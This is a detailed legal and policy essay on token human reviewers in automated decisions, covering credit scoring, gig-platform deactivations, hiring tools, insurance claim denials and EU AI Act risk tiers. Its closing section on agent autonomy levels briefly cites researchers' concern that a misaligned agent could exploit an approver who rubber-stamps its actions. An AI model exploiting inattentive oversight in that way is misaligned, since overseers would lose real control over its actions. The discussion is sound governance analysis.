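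Now the lender adds an employee, who sees "410, decline" on a screen and clicks to confirm. If that click counts as human involvement, none of those duties apply. The applicant can still ask for a copy of her data and have the debt removed, but she has to think to ask, and nobody has to tell her that a score decided her application.

The right to human intervention therefore belongs only to people whose cases no human has considered. Withholding it from everyone else makes sense if a person has really reviewed their files. When the reviewer is nominal, the applicant loses the right even though nobody has reviewed the file.

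The lender also makes the initial classification itself, and no regulator approves it in advance. An applicant who receives a refusal letter cannot tell whether anyone read her file. This is probably why both leading court cases began with people asking for information.

### SCHUFA: the score as the decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that scores how likely consumers are to repay and supplies the scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her her data and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined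 to act, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which put the question to the CJEU.

SCHUFA argued that it ran the software but made no decision, and that the bank, which had its own staff, decided. The Wiesbaden judges noted that this would leave OQ unable to get an explanation from either company. SCHUFA knew how the score worked but would not have to explain it to her, and the bank might have to but lacked the knowledge to do so.

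The CJEU agreed that this reading would risk circumvention. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", which the CJEU considered enough to meet this test.

The judges placed the decision at an earlier point, where no human took part, and treated the banks' behaviour as evidence that the score significantly affected people. They did not ask whether the bank's employees were attentive, trained or senior, so a bank cannot change the result by having a better-qualified employee sign off. The result depends on how often staff depart from the score. This is close to what engineers call the override rate, the share of a system's outputs that a human reviewer changes or rejects.

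This makes the ruling hard to evade by adding a nominal reviewer, but it also covers some decisions that people really do review. Staff who read every file carefully and nearly always agreed with the score would produce the same pattern of refusals as staff who read nothing.

The ruling's reach is uncertain. The legal site Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the outcome rests on a factual finding about how banks used this score. The court gave no figure for "strongly". If a low score leads to refusal in 99 cases out of 100, the score presumably qualifies, but 60 out of 100 would be much harder to judge. After the judgment, SCHUFA said most of its customers had told it that scores were important but usually not the only deciding factor, an answer that would also keep its scores outside Article 22.

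The court also stressed that three parties were involved. A lender that scores applicants with its own software both makes the decision and can explain the score, so the gap that worried the judges does not arise in the same form. Still, an in-house score that settles nearly every application fits the court's broad idea of a "decision" just as well, and an applicant would have a decent argument that the decision is still solely automated even if a person later clicks to approve it.

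### Uber: the symbolic reviewer

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal addressed the reviewer's role more directly in April 2023. Uber had deactivated the accounts of four drivers, three working in Britain and one in Portugal, after concluding they had committed fraud. The drivers lost their income from the app and, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, had no personal contact with Uber. They asked for information about the decisions, including the logic behind them. Uber refused, arguing that the decisions were not solely automated because a specialist team in Kraków had reviewed what the fraud software flagged.

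The court of first instance had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that the human reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as the barristers' chambers Fountain Court (2023) reports. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and having a review team did not help Uber because it had not shown what qualifications or knowledge its reviewers had.

It made sense to put the burden on Uber, since only Uber could know what happened in Kraków. A company that relies on its reviewers has to be able to describe their work, and an organisation chart is not enough to do that.

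The drivers won information but did not get their jobs back. *Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports that the court held that Uber had wrongly rejected three of the four requests, and that the fourth driver had not sufficiently shown that theirs was wrongly rejected. Uber also relied on trade secrets, but it had not argued that refusing everything was necessary and proportionate to protect them.

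In October 2023 an Amsterdam court found that Uber had still not complied with the order to provide the information. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, in *Netherlands* (2023), records €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance.

### The UK's definition since February 2026

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* addresses the token reviewer in British statute by replacing Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The provisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that they are not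 retroactive.

The same Act made it much easier for companies to use solely automated decisions. *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (Inside Privacy) quotes the ICO describing the change as one from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". For most such decisions, a company no longer needs a contract, a law or explicit consent. It must tell people about the decisions, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request, and let them contest the result. The stricter rules now apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data.

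Both changes reduce the incentive to use a token reviewer. The definition makes the reviewer less likely to keep a decision from counting as solely automated, and the lighter duties leave less to gain from trying. A British lender that fakes a review now avoids four safeguards, while a French lender that does the same might avoid a ban. But people in Britain have lost most of the ban's protection, including those whose lenders would have obeyed it.

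Article 22D lets the government specify, by regulations that Parliament must approve, cases in which human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. A minister could use this power to declare that approving benefit decisions in batches does not count, or that a brief check is enough.

The Act also contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services, under which a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An officer who could step in but never does would be enough to keep a decision from counting as entirely automated, although a bank employee in the same role would probably fail the test in Article 22A.

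EPIC, an American privacy group, objected that the ICO's draft guidance on the new rules doesn't cover decisions in which a person acts solely on the software's conclusion, which EPIC says allows "the simple loophole of a human pressing a button". The draft partly addresses this objection. Among other criteria, it requires the person to assess the decision and have the authority to change it before it takes effect, so someone who only presses the button does not count. EPIC's concern applies better to enforcement, because the company itself still decides whether its employee meets those criteria.

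### What the ICO found among employers

For *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO gathered evidence between March 2025 and January 2026 from more than 30 employers that used automated tools in hiring. Typical tools scored written applications, behavioural games or interview transcripts. Most employers believed that the tools only supported their managers' decisions, but the ICO concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions.

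In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO describes a manager who can see each candidate's answers along with a red, amber or green score. The manager is trained to review all the scores. In practice, the manager concentrates on the green candidates, may look at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a trained person with full access to the file entered them. The green candidates in the same round may have had a proper human decision.

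The problem is mostly the number of decisions to review. In one of the ICO's examples, a company receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles, so it will reject about 9,900 people. Reviewing each rejection for three minutes would take 495 hours, or more than twelve weeks of full-time work, which the company bought the tool to avoid. The ICO found that the conflict between efficiency and human involvement was most noticeable at the point of rejection, which is also where a mistake harms the candidate most.

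Employers that thought they were not making automated decisions did not tell candidates about them or put the required safeguards in place. However, the ICO found that many had ordinary procedures for contesting a hiring decision, which they could build on.

The employers volunteered, the ICO did not audit them, and it does not say how many employers it means by "many". Volunteers may well be more careful than other employers, in which case the problem is more common than the report suggests. A survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking firm, also suggests that the problem is common. The ICO reports that 37 percent of them automated their rejections entirely.

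The ICO lets employers either arrange real human involvement in each decision about each candidate, or accept that the decisions are automated and apply the safeguards. Under the UK's lighter rules, the second option may often be more honest and cheaper.

### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed relaxing Article 22, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. One change would have made clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal kept the word "solely", so companies would still have had a reason to add a reviewer, though a weaker one.

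Governments appear to have dropped the changes to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found in March that the changes no longer seemed to be in the first compromise text in the Council, which represents the member states. *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a June note from the Council's presidency, lists the main GDPR amendments in a later draft and includes none on automated decisions.

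The Council announced its agreed position in *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October. Negotiations on a final text will begin once the European Parliament has settled its own position, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects in February 2027. Parliament could in principle revive the amendment, but for now Article 22 still applies in the form the CJEU interpreted.

### New York City's hiring law

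New York City tried to avoid the weakness of "solely" by choosing a broader phrase. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates and is used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias by sex, race and ethnicity within the previous year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

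"Substantially assist" sounds as if it would cover a manager who leans on a score. But the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, adopted a narrower definition in its rules. A tool is covered only if the employer does one of the following:

- relies on the output alone, with no other factor considered;
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses the output to overrule conclusions reached from other factors, including human judgement.

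An employer can stay outside all three by having a manager weigh the score and a CV equally, so that the score counts no more than the other criterion. A score can also decide the outcome with less than half the formal weight. If experience counts for 55 percent and the score for 45, the tool appears to be outside the law, but the score determines the whole ranking when every applicant is a new graduate with the same mark for experience.

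Outsiders cannot see any of this. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates. Some of the roughly 95 percent of employers without a posted audit may have been breaking the law, but others may have used no such tool or decided that their managers' discretion kept the tool outside the definition. The researchers call the result "null compliance" because the absence of an audit could mean any of these things.

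Enforcement has clarified little. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's auditor, reported that the department had received only two complaints about these tools in the first two years. The city's helpline misrouted three-quarters of the auditors' test calls. The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

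The word "potential" matters because a website does not show how much weight a manager gives to a score. Even so, the difference between 1 and 17 suggests that the department did not look very hard. It could hardly rely on complaints, since candidates who receive no notice have little reason to suspect that a tool was used.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

The best-known figures on how fast a person can sign off on a decision come from American health insurance. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong described PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), an internal system at the insurer Cigna, in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023). The software checked whether the treatment on each claim was on Cigna's list of accepted treatments for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't, the software passed the claim to a Cigna doctor, who signed the denial.

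Company records showed that the doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, 300,000 claims would take about 100 hours of doctors' time, whereas spending five minutes on each would take 25,000 hours. One doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a single month, which would take about 20 hours at the average speed. A former Cigna doctor said they could work this fast because they approved denials in batches, 50 in ten seconds.

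These doctors were there because state laws and the terms of many health plans require a doctor to decide whether treatment was medically necessary, and their signatures met that requirement at very little cost to Cigna. They were not there to keep Cigna in a lower tier, and Article 22 does not apply to American insurers.

Cigna disputed the reporting. It said that PxDx sped up payment for common, fairly inexpensive tests and procedures, and that it simply matched codes and didn't use AI. It also said that reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was refused care. That last point is true, but a patient whose claim is denied can still have to pay the bill.

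The point about code matching is stronger. If a fixed list settles the matter, people made the real judgement when they wrote the list, and a doctor who reads each file may have little to add. The ICO reasons similarly about kill questions. But medical necessity usually depends on the patient, and a list of codes cannot show that this patient had an unusual reason for a test, which is presumably why the rules call for a doctor.

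Patients sued in several courts. In the leading case, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, a federal judge in California dismissed some of the claims in March 2025 and let others proceed. The plans assigned decisions on medical necessity to a medical director. The judge accepted that, if the patients' allegations were true, Cigna had abused its discretion by reading this to let software decide. The judge ruled only on whether the case could continue and did not decide how the doctors had worked. Still, the ruling suggests that a contract naming a human decision-maker can give people a claim even where no law on automated decisions applies.

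### Reviewing a sample or only the rejections

Companies with too many cases for one person to review often have that person review only some of them. Suppose an employer receives 10,000 applications, and its software recommends rejecting 9,000 and advancing 1,000. The table applies the ICO's draft guidance, whose test is whether a human was involved in each decision, and assumes that each review is thorough.

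| What the person reviews | Decisions with human involvement | Solely automated decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A random sample of 500, before the results go out | 500 | 9,500 |
| Every recommended rejection, before the results go out | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Every recommended advance, before the results go out | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Only cases in which an applicant complains afterwards | 0 | 10,000 |

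Reviewing complaints can satisfy the duty to provide human intervention, but it comes too late to change the classification. The draft gives the example of a bank that sets credit limits by algorithm and involves a person only if the customer challenges the result. The ICO treats those decisions as lacking meaningful human involvement.

Having the person check every rejection covers the people most likely to be harmed. Cigna's process worked this way, with doctors signing only the denials. But the other 1,000 decisions remain solely automated, and neither Article 22 nor its British replacement is limited to unfavourable decisions, though the UK's rules for the police cover only adverse effects. An automated loan approval may carry a high interest rate. In recruitment, a candidate whom the software wrongly advances takes a place from someone else, and a reviewer who sees only the rejected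 files cannot notice the mistake.

Article 22 also seems to call for a case-by-case answer, since it protects a person from "a decision". SCHUFA complicates this a little, because the court relied on what happened in almost all cases. On that reasoning, a score could still be an automated decision even for the rare applicant whose file a bank employee studied closely.

Reviewing a random sample is a good way to check the software's quality but a poor form of human involvement in the decisions. If 5 percent of the 9,000 rejections are wrong, 450 people were wrongly rejected. A sample of 500 applications would contain about 22 of them, enough to show a careful reviewer that something is wrong with the software. The reviewer can correct those 22, but the other 428 or so stay rejected unless the employer reopens their cases.

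## Human involvement in the EU AI Act's risk classes

Under data protection law, an employer can try to argue that rejections are not "solely automated" because a manager clicks through them, but as the European Commission reads the EU AI Act, that manager does not change the risk class of the employer's software. The Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose, and a tool for choosing job applicants has the same purpose whether or not anyone checks its results. Human involvement still matters for the exemptions, and in one rule about AI-written text it removes a duty entirely.

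### How a system becomes high-risk

An AI system can be classed as high-risk if it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, or if its use appears in Annex III. The annex is an exhaustive list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Its entries are fairly specific. For example, it includes software that scores a person's creditworthiness but not software that scores only companies.

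Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. It has to manage the system's risks, check its training data, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and complete a conformity assessment before selling it. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has fewer duties.

Whether a system falls under Annex III depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026) call this "the only relevant determinant". Human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", because it cannot change what the system is for. A provider cannot exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement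 for human involvement".

One entry in Annex III covers systems intended "to make decisions" about the terms of someone's work, promotion or dismissal. The Commission reads this to include cases in which a human formally takes the decision but relies significantly on the software. The CJEU similarly treated a credit score as a decision when banks drew strongly on it.

A practical argument for classifying a system by its purpose is that the provider has to classify it before selling it, and cannot know then how each customer will use it. If 200 employers buy the same ranking tool, some managers will read every file and others will follow the ranking. If the class depended on how carefully managers reviewed the files, the same product would be in two tiers at once.

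Providers have a good deal of control over a system's intended purpose, as car makers do over "design intent", but under the Act more of what the company tells its customers counts. If the terms of service for a general-purpose chatbot forbid its use in hiring but the company's website shows it ranking CVs, the European Commission would still treat hiring as part of its purpose. High-risk uses are also included when a company's materials present a system as suitable for almost anything without consistently excluding those uses. A customer can change the purpose too. An employer that sets up an ordinary document tool to rank applicants may become the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties.

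The guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. Comments on the draft closed on 23 July 2026, according to *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. It does not appear to have done so by early December, so the passages on human involvement could still change. The main point would probably stay the same, because Annex III does not define any of its listed uses by whether a human reviews the result.

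### The four exemptions

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that does not pose a significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". It sets out four conditions, and meeting one is enough. The European Commission wants providers to read the conditions narrowly, but accepts that a system meeting one may be exempt even if some risk remains.

| Condition | The human's part | An example that qualifies | What disqualifies a system |
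| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow procedural task | Makes the assessment | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring, ranking, or marking material as "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving finished human work | Has already reached a result | Flagging contradictions in a finished document | Producing a materially different result |
| Detecting decision patterns or deviations from them | Has already decided, and properly reviews what the system flags | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones | Proposing a new assessment, or changing the old one without proper review |
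| Preparatory task | Makes the assessment afterwards | Giving an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending an outcome or evaluating the particular case |

A person has a substantial job under every one of these conditions. The Commission therefore treats human involvement as relevant to an exemption, but only as evidence that the software's own task is small. Adding an employee to approve its software's scores does not help a lender qualify. The lender might well qualify if it dropped the scores and had its staff assess the bank statements, using software only to convert them into a common format.

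The draft limits the condition on improving human work by requiring that the improvement leave the affected person's rights and legal or economic position unchanged. Software may make a refusal letter clearer, for example, but it may not turn the refusal into an approval. This prevents a caseworker from entering "refuse" on every file as a placeholder and letting the software "improve" the results, because each refusal would have to stand as the real decision.

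The condition on detecting deviations gives a nominal human a better chance of keeping a system in a lower risk tier, because it is the only condition that mentions human review. Suppose officials have decided 1,000 benefit claims, and the software flags 80 as out of line with earlier decisions. If an official reopens all 80, rechecks the evidence and reverses 15, the software has prompted a review. If the official reverses all 80 without opening them, the software has in effect decided 80 claims.

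The Commission asks for a "meaningful and comprehensive" review that considers the material behind the original decision as well as the software's output. The software must also give information about each discrepancy, since an official can do little with a flag alone. But the deployer carries out the review, and the provider classifies the system before any review takes place. A provider can require proper review in its instructions and claim the exemption in good faith, and the deployer's officials can then reverse every decision the software flags without proper review. Using the system this way may change its purpose, but someone would have to notice the change.

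Whether software's work counts as preparatory depends on how close its output comes to the final decision. Giving an official who is deciding a benefit claim general information, such as the rules on jurisdiction, can count as preparatory. If the software evaluates that claimant's case, the Commission considers its role decisive, even though the official still has to decide.

A system cannot qualify under any of the four conditions if it profiles people, for example by evaluating their work performance, finances, health or reliability. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve any judgement about them. In another example from the draft, a tool that looks for unusual patterns in hiring decisions can qualify if it works on anonymised records of past decisions, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

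The profiling rule may do more to stop a nominal reviewer from keeping a system in a lower risk class than the Commission's statement that human involvement has no effect. One reason is that the rule is in the Act itself and so binds everyone. It also works whatever the reviewer does, because the software has already evaluated the applicant by the time a person sees the score.

### A recruitment tool that ranks and one that files

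Suppose a software company sells a hiring tool, and one of its customers receives 2,000 applications for 40 jobs. The tool scores each applicant from 0 to 100 and ranks them. A manager can open any file, move any candidate up or down, or ignore the list.

The company learns that its tool is high-risk. It renames the tool an "application organiser" and rewrites the brochure to say that the software only sorts files and that managers make every decision, but does not change the code. Later it builds a different product, which reads each application, copies the degrees, dates and job titles into fixed fields, and stores them in a database without scoring anyone.

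| Question | Ranking tool | Same tool, described as sorting files | Filing tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is it for recruitment? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is its task narrow and procedural? | No, it scores and ranks | No, it still scores and ranks | Yes |
| Does it improve finished human work? | No, nobody has assessed the applicants | No | No |
| Does it detect deviations from past decisions? | No | No | No |
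| Is its task preparatory? | No, it evaluates each applicant | No | Probably |
| Does it profile people? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Class | High-risk | High-risk | Exempt |

The manager's freedom to overrule the ranking does not take the system out of the high-risk class. In the Commission's example of a high-risk ranking tool, recruiters "retain discretion to review, override, or supplement" its recommendations, but the rankings remain a primary input to their decisions. Another example is a background-checking tool that labels applicants low, medium or high risk. Human review is formally part of the process, but employers may drop "high risk" applicants before anyone opens their files.

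Renaming the tool does not change its risk class, because the technical documentation, which is part of the evidence of purpose, would still describe a scoring system. The word "sorting" is also ambiguous, since it can mean sorting applicants by merit, which is high-risk, or sorting their papers by type, which is not. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as a high-risk use, while the draft guidelines exempt software that organises the information in CVs.

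The filing tool avoids the high-risk class because it leaves the assessment to people. (The draft calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the paragraph on preparatory tasks. Either ground would exempt the tool.) At three minutes per application, someone still has to spend 100 hours reading. An employer can't easily exploit this exemption with a nominal human, because the tool produces no ranking for a careless manager to approve. The reading time also makes the tool harder to sell, so the company has a reason to add a "best match" button in a later version, which would make the tool high-risk.

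Searching is harder to classify. The draft exempts a searchable CV database, but it classifies a tool as high-risk if it takes a recruiter's criteria, such as years of experience, and returns a shortlist from job boards and CV databases. A recruiter who searches the exempt database for accountants with five years' experience and gets 30 names has something very like a shortlist. Perhaps the best distinction is between software that applies exact conditions set by the recruiter and software that judges how well each person fits, but the Commission does not put it that way.

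### Splitting a system into exempt parts

The company might instead sell the tool as two modules, one that files the applications and one that calculates a score from the filed fields. The filing module would be exempt if sold alone, and the company could try to describe the scoring module as a small calculation.

The European Commission would treat several AI systems as one if they form part of a larger system and their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals. An exemption for one module would not extend to the whole. The same would apply to AI agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. If one agent reads CVs, a second compares them with the job description and a third drafts the invitations, the company could not obtain an exemption by describing only the third agent's task.

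Separable parts can stay exempt. Software that schedules interviews from calendars qualifies if it plays no part in deciding whom to interview. So does a tool that checks whether a lawyer's bar membership number is valid, as long as it reports only "confirmed" or "not confirmed" and leaves staff to handle any problems.

Responsibility is less clear when different companies sell the parts. Each seller might have a reasonable claim to an exemption, and the employer that connects the parts might not realise that it has built a high-risk system. The employer could then become the provider of the combined system. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how responsibility moves along this chain.

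### Who checks the exemption

A provider decides for itself whether Article 6(3) applies. Before selling the system, the provider must write an assessment that describes the system's intended purpose, explains why it falls under Annex III, identifies which of the article's conditions it meets, and shows why it does not profile people. The provider must also register the system in an EU database and give the assessment to a market surveillance authority on request.

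The Commission proposed deleting the registration duty as part of the 2026 amendments to the Act, but its draft guidelines, which already use the postponed dates from those amendments, still include the duty. Without registration, authorities would find it much harder to know which companies had exempted themselves.

If an authority doubts an exemption, it can evaluate the system, order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and require other corrections. It can also fine a provider that misclassified a system in order to avoid those rules. For breaches of a provider's duties, Article 99 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies. Because the fine for misclassification depends on intent, a provider that made an honest mistake may only have to correct it. This gives a provider caught with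 a weak exemption a strong reason to claim that the mistake was honest.

No authority approves an exemption beforehand, so all of this happens after the provider has claimed one, possibly after years of sales. Osborne Clarke warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect, which suggests that some will claim it by mistake.

The duties to document and register apply to a provider that accepts that its system is on the Annex III list but claims an exemption. A provider that decides its system isn't on the list at all does not have to register it, and so leaves less of a trace. The company with the hiring tool, for example, might market it as general document software and never mention recruitment. This is a bolder claim than an exemption, and an authority could reject it, but only after finding the unregistered product.

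The same concern has come up over the Act's separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. In an open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argue that the most demanding obligations depend on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to check those declarations.

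### Oversight inside the high-risk class

Once the company accepts that its ranking tool is high-risk, human oversight becomes compulsory. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must let overseers understand what the system can and cannot do, spot anomalies, interpret outputs and remain aware of automation bias. To the same extent, it must let them override outputs, decide not to use the system, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

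Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

A token overseer could still appear to satisfy nearly all of these requirements. Suppose the employer appoints an HR employee, sends them on a half-day course with a slide on automation bias, gives them written authority to change any ranking and shows them the stop button. The overseer then has 72 seconds for each application and confirms what the software recommends. Article 14 lists what the overseer must be able to do, but it does not set a minimum time per case or require the overseer to examine every output.

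A regulator would have decent arguments against this employer. Someone so rushed arguably lacks the "necessary support", and it is hard to call the oversight effective. The logs might also show thousands of confirmations and no changes, though a good system could produce the same record. But the employer has a document for each requirement, while the regulator would have to base its case on "support" and "effective", which are both rather general words.

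Technical standards may eventually make those words more specific. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published by then. The rest were still in development.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a crowd by their face. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities. The second check adds little if the reviewers approve matches without examining them. For example, if each reviewer independently accepts 99 percent of false matches, about 98 percent still get through.

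Some deployers, including public bodies and banks that score people's credit, must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it and describe how they will carry out human oversight. Uuk reports that the Commission is taking comments on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027, and that deployers will have to notify the authority of the results. A regulator could compare the description with the logs. The description alone doesn't show whether reviewers are careful in practice, because it only records what the deployer plans to do.

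Under the AI Act, the people affected by a decision keep protections even with a token overseer, whereas they could lose such protections under Article 22 of the GDPR. A deployer must tell people when it uses an Annex III system to make decisions about them or to "assist in making" such decisions. If a manager rejects a job applicant while looking at an AI system's ranking, the applicant is therefore entitled to know about the system, however carefully the manager read the application. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the applicant considers harmful, they can usually also ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

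### AI-written text and the responsible editor

Article 50(4) is closer to the rules on supervised cars and reviewed loans, because human review can remove a duty. An organisation must disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if it publishes the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty does not apply if the text "has undergone a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

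Suppose a local news site uses AI to write 300 reports a day on council meetings and planning applications. Each report needs a disclosure unless a human reviews it. The site then hires an editor, who has 96 seconds per report in an eight-hour day, checks for obvious nonsense and presses "publish". The site can argue that it no longer needs the disclosures. If it drops them, readers can't tell these reports from ones that a journalist wrote.

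The wording of Article 50(4) gives the site some support. Article 6(3) requires "proper" human review of the deviations a system detects, but Article 50(4) omits the word "proper". It also does not specify what the editor must check, how long the review should take or what record the publisher must keep. A log with the editor's name and a time for each article would show that a review took place, but not whether the editor had compared the report with the council's minutes. To check that, a regulator would need something like the editor's corrections or a sample of reports the editor had held back.

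Editorial responsibility protects less against a nominal editor than it might seem to. The company that owns the site can hold it, so no particular employee has to answer for the text. It does give the owner a reason to care about mistakes, since a publisher that accepts responsibility for an article may find it harder to blame the software for a libel. That is a reasonable argument for the exception, without which a careful publisher would have to put the same label on a thoroughly checked article as on one that nobody had read.

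The exception also covers only text, so an editor's approval does not free a publisher from disclosing a deepfake (a realistic fake image, recording or video). Under Article 50(2), the company that provides the writing software generally has to add a machine-detectable mark showing that its output is AI-generated, whether or not an editor later reviews it. Readers won't see the mark, and it may not survive editing, but it gives researchers and regulators some chance of tracing unlabelled text.

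### When the duties apply

The rule on AI-written text already applies. Piñeiro (2026) reported in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* that the Commission published its guidelines on the Act's transparency duties on 20 July, less than two weeks before those duties took effect.

The high-risk rules for Annex III were due to start on the same day, 2 August 2026, but the amendment postponed them by 16 months. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attribute the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

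| Duty | Applies from |
| --- | --- |
| Disclosure of AI-written text on matters of public interest, Article 50(4) | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking, Article 50(2), for systems already on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk rules for Annex III uses, including oversight under Articles 14 and 26 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

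Until December 2027, the company can sell its ranking tool without meeting the high-risk requirements, whatever the manager does. Systems already in use by then may be exempt for longer, because under a transitional rule the requirements apply to them only once their designs change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their designs haven't changed. Employers that use the tool in the meantime must still follow the GDPR, under which the manager's part in each rejection matters.

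## The approver who keeps an AI agent below full autonomy

Under the EU AI Act, an AI agent that ranks job applicants would be high-risk even if it asked a manager before every step. In some other schemes, an agent's grade depends much more on the manager. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels, each defined by what the user does. At Level 4 the agent occasionally needs a person's approval, and at Level 5, full autonomy, it never does. A person who approves everything without reading it can therefore be all that keeps an agent at Level 4.

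### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define autonomy by how far a developer has designed an agent to work without its user. They illustrate the levels with a single request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The agent has the same model and tools at every level.

| Level | User's role | What the user can do | What the agent does for the report |
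| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | Plan and direct all the work | Suggests searches and summarises pages on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Edit the plan, share out tasks, take over at any time | Reads the literature while the user analyses data |
| 3 | Consultant | Give feedback, pause the agent, request changes | Does the research and asks which areas to explore |
| 4 | Approver | Supply passwords, remove obstacles, sign off on important actions | Does the research and asks the user to confirm the format |
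| 5 | Observer | Read the logs and press an emergency off-switch | Does everything |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult the user before each action, and a weak one can run unattended on simple jobs. They also separate autonomy from the range of actions an agent's tools allow. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can't do much, but it is highly autonomous if it does calculations in the background all day.

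This separation helps developers decide how much control to leave with users. But if a regulator attached duties to the levels, a developer could move an agent from Level 5 to Level 4 by adding a confirmation box, without changing what the agent can do.

Feng and colleagues recognise the risk. Their open questions about Level 4 include how to avoid "meaningless rubber stamping" and how to stop a misaligned agent from exploiting a user who has stopped paying attention. They also note that if a Level 4 agent can make money once a user gives "a simple approval", its risks are similar to those of a Level 5 agent that makes money on its own.

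### Who uses the levels

The five levels are a research proposal that nobody has to follow, but other frameworks have adopted them. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for agents that organisations build for themselves, uses all five and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) used the levels to help select and describe 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They worked from public information and correspondence with developers and did not test how the agents behaved, so their ratings reflect what a product offers more than what its users do.

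Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority has also adapted the levels. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reduces them to four, according to whether a person approves every action, significant steps, only critical steps, or nothing. The framework is guidance for organisations, and none of the four levels creates a legal duty.

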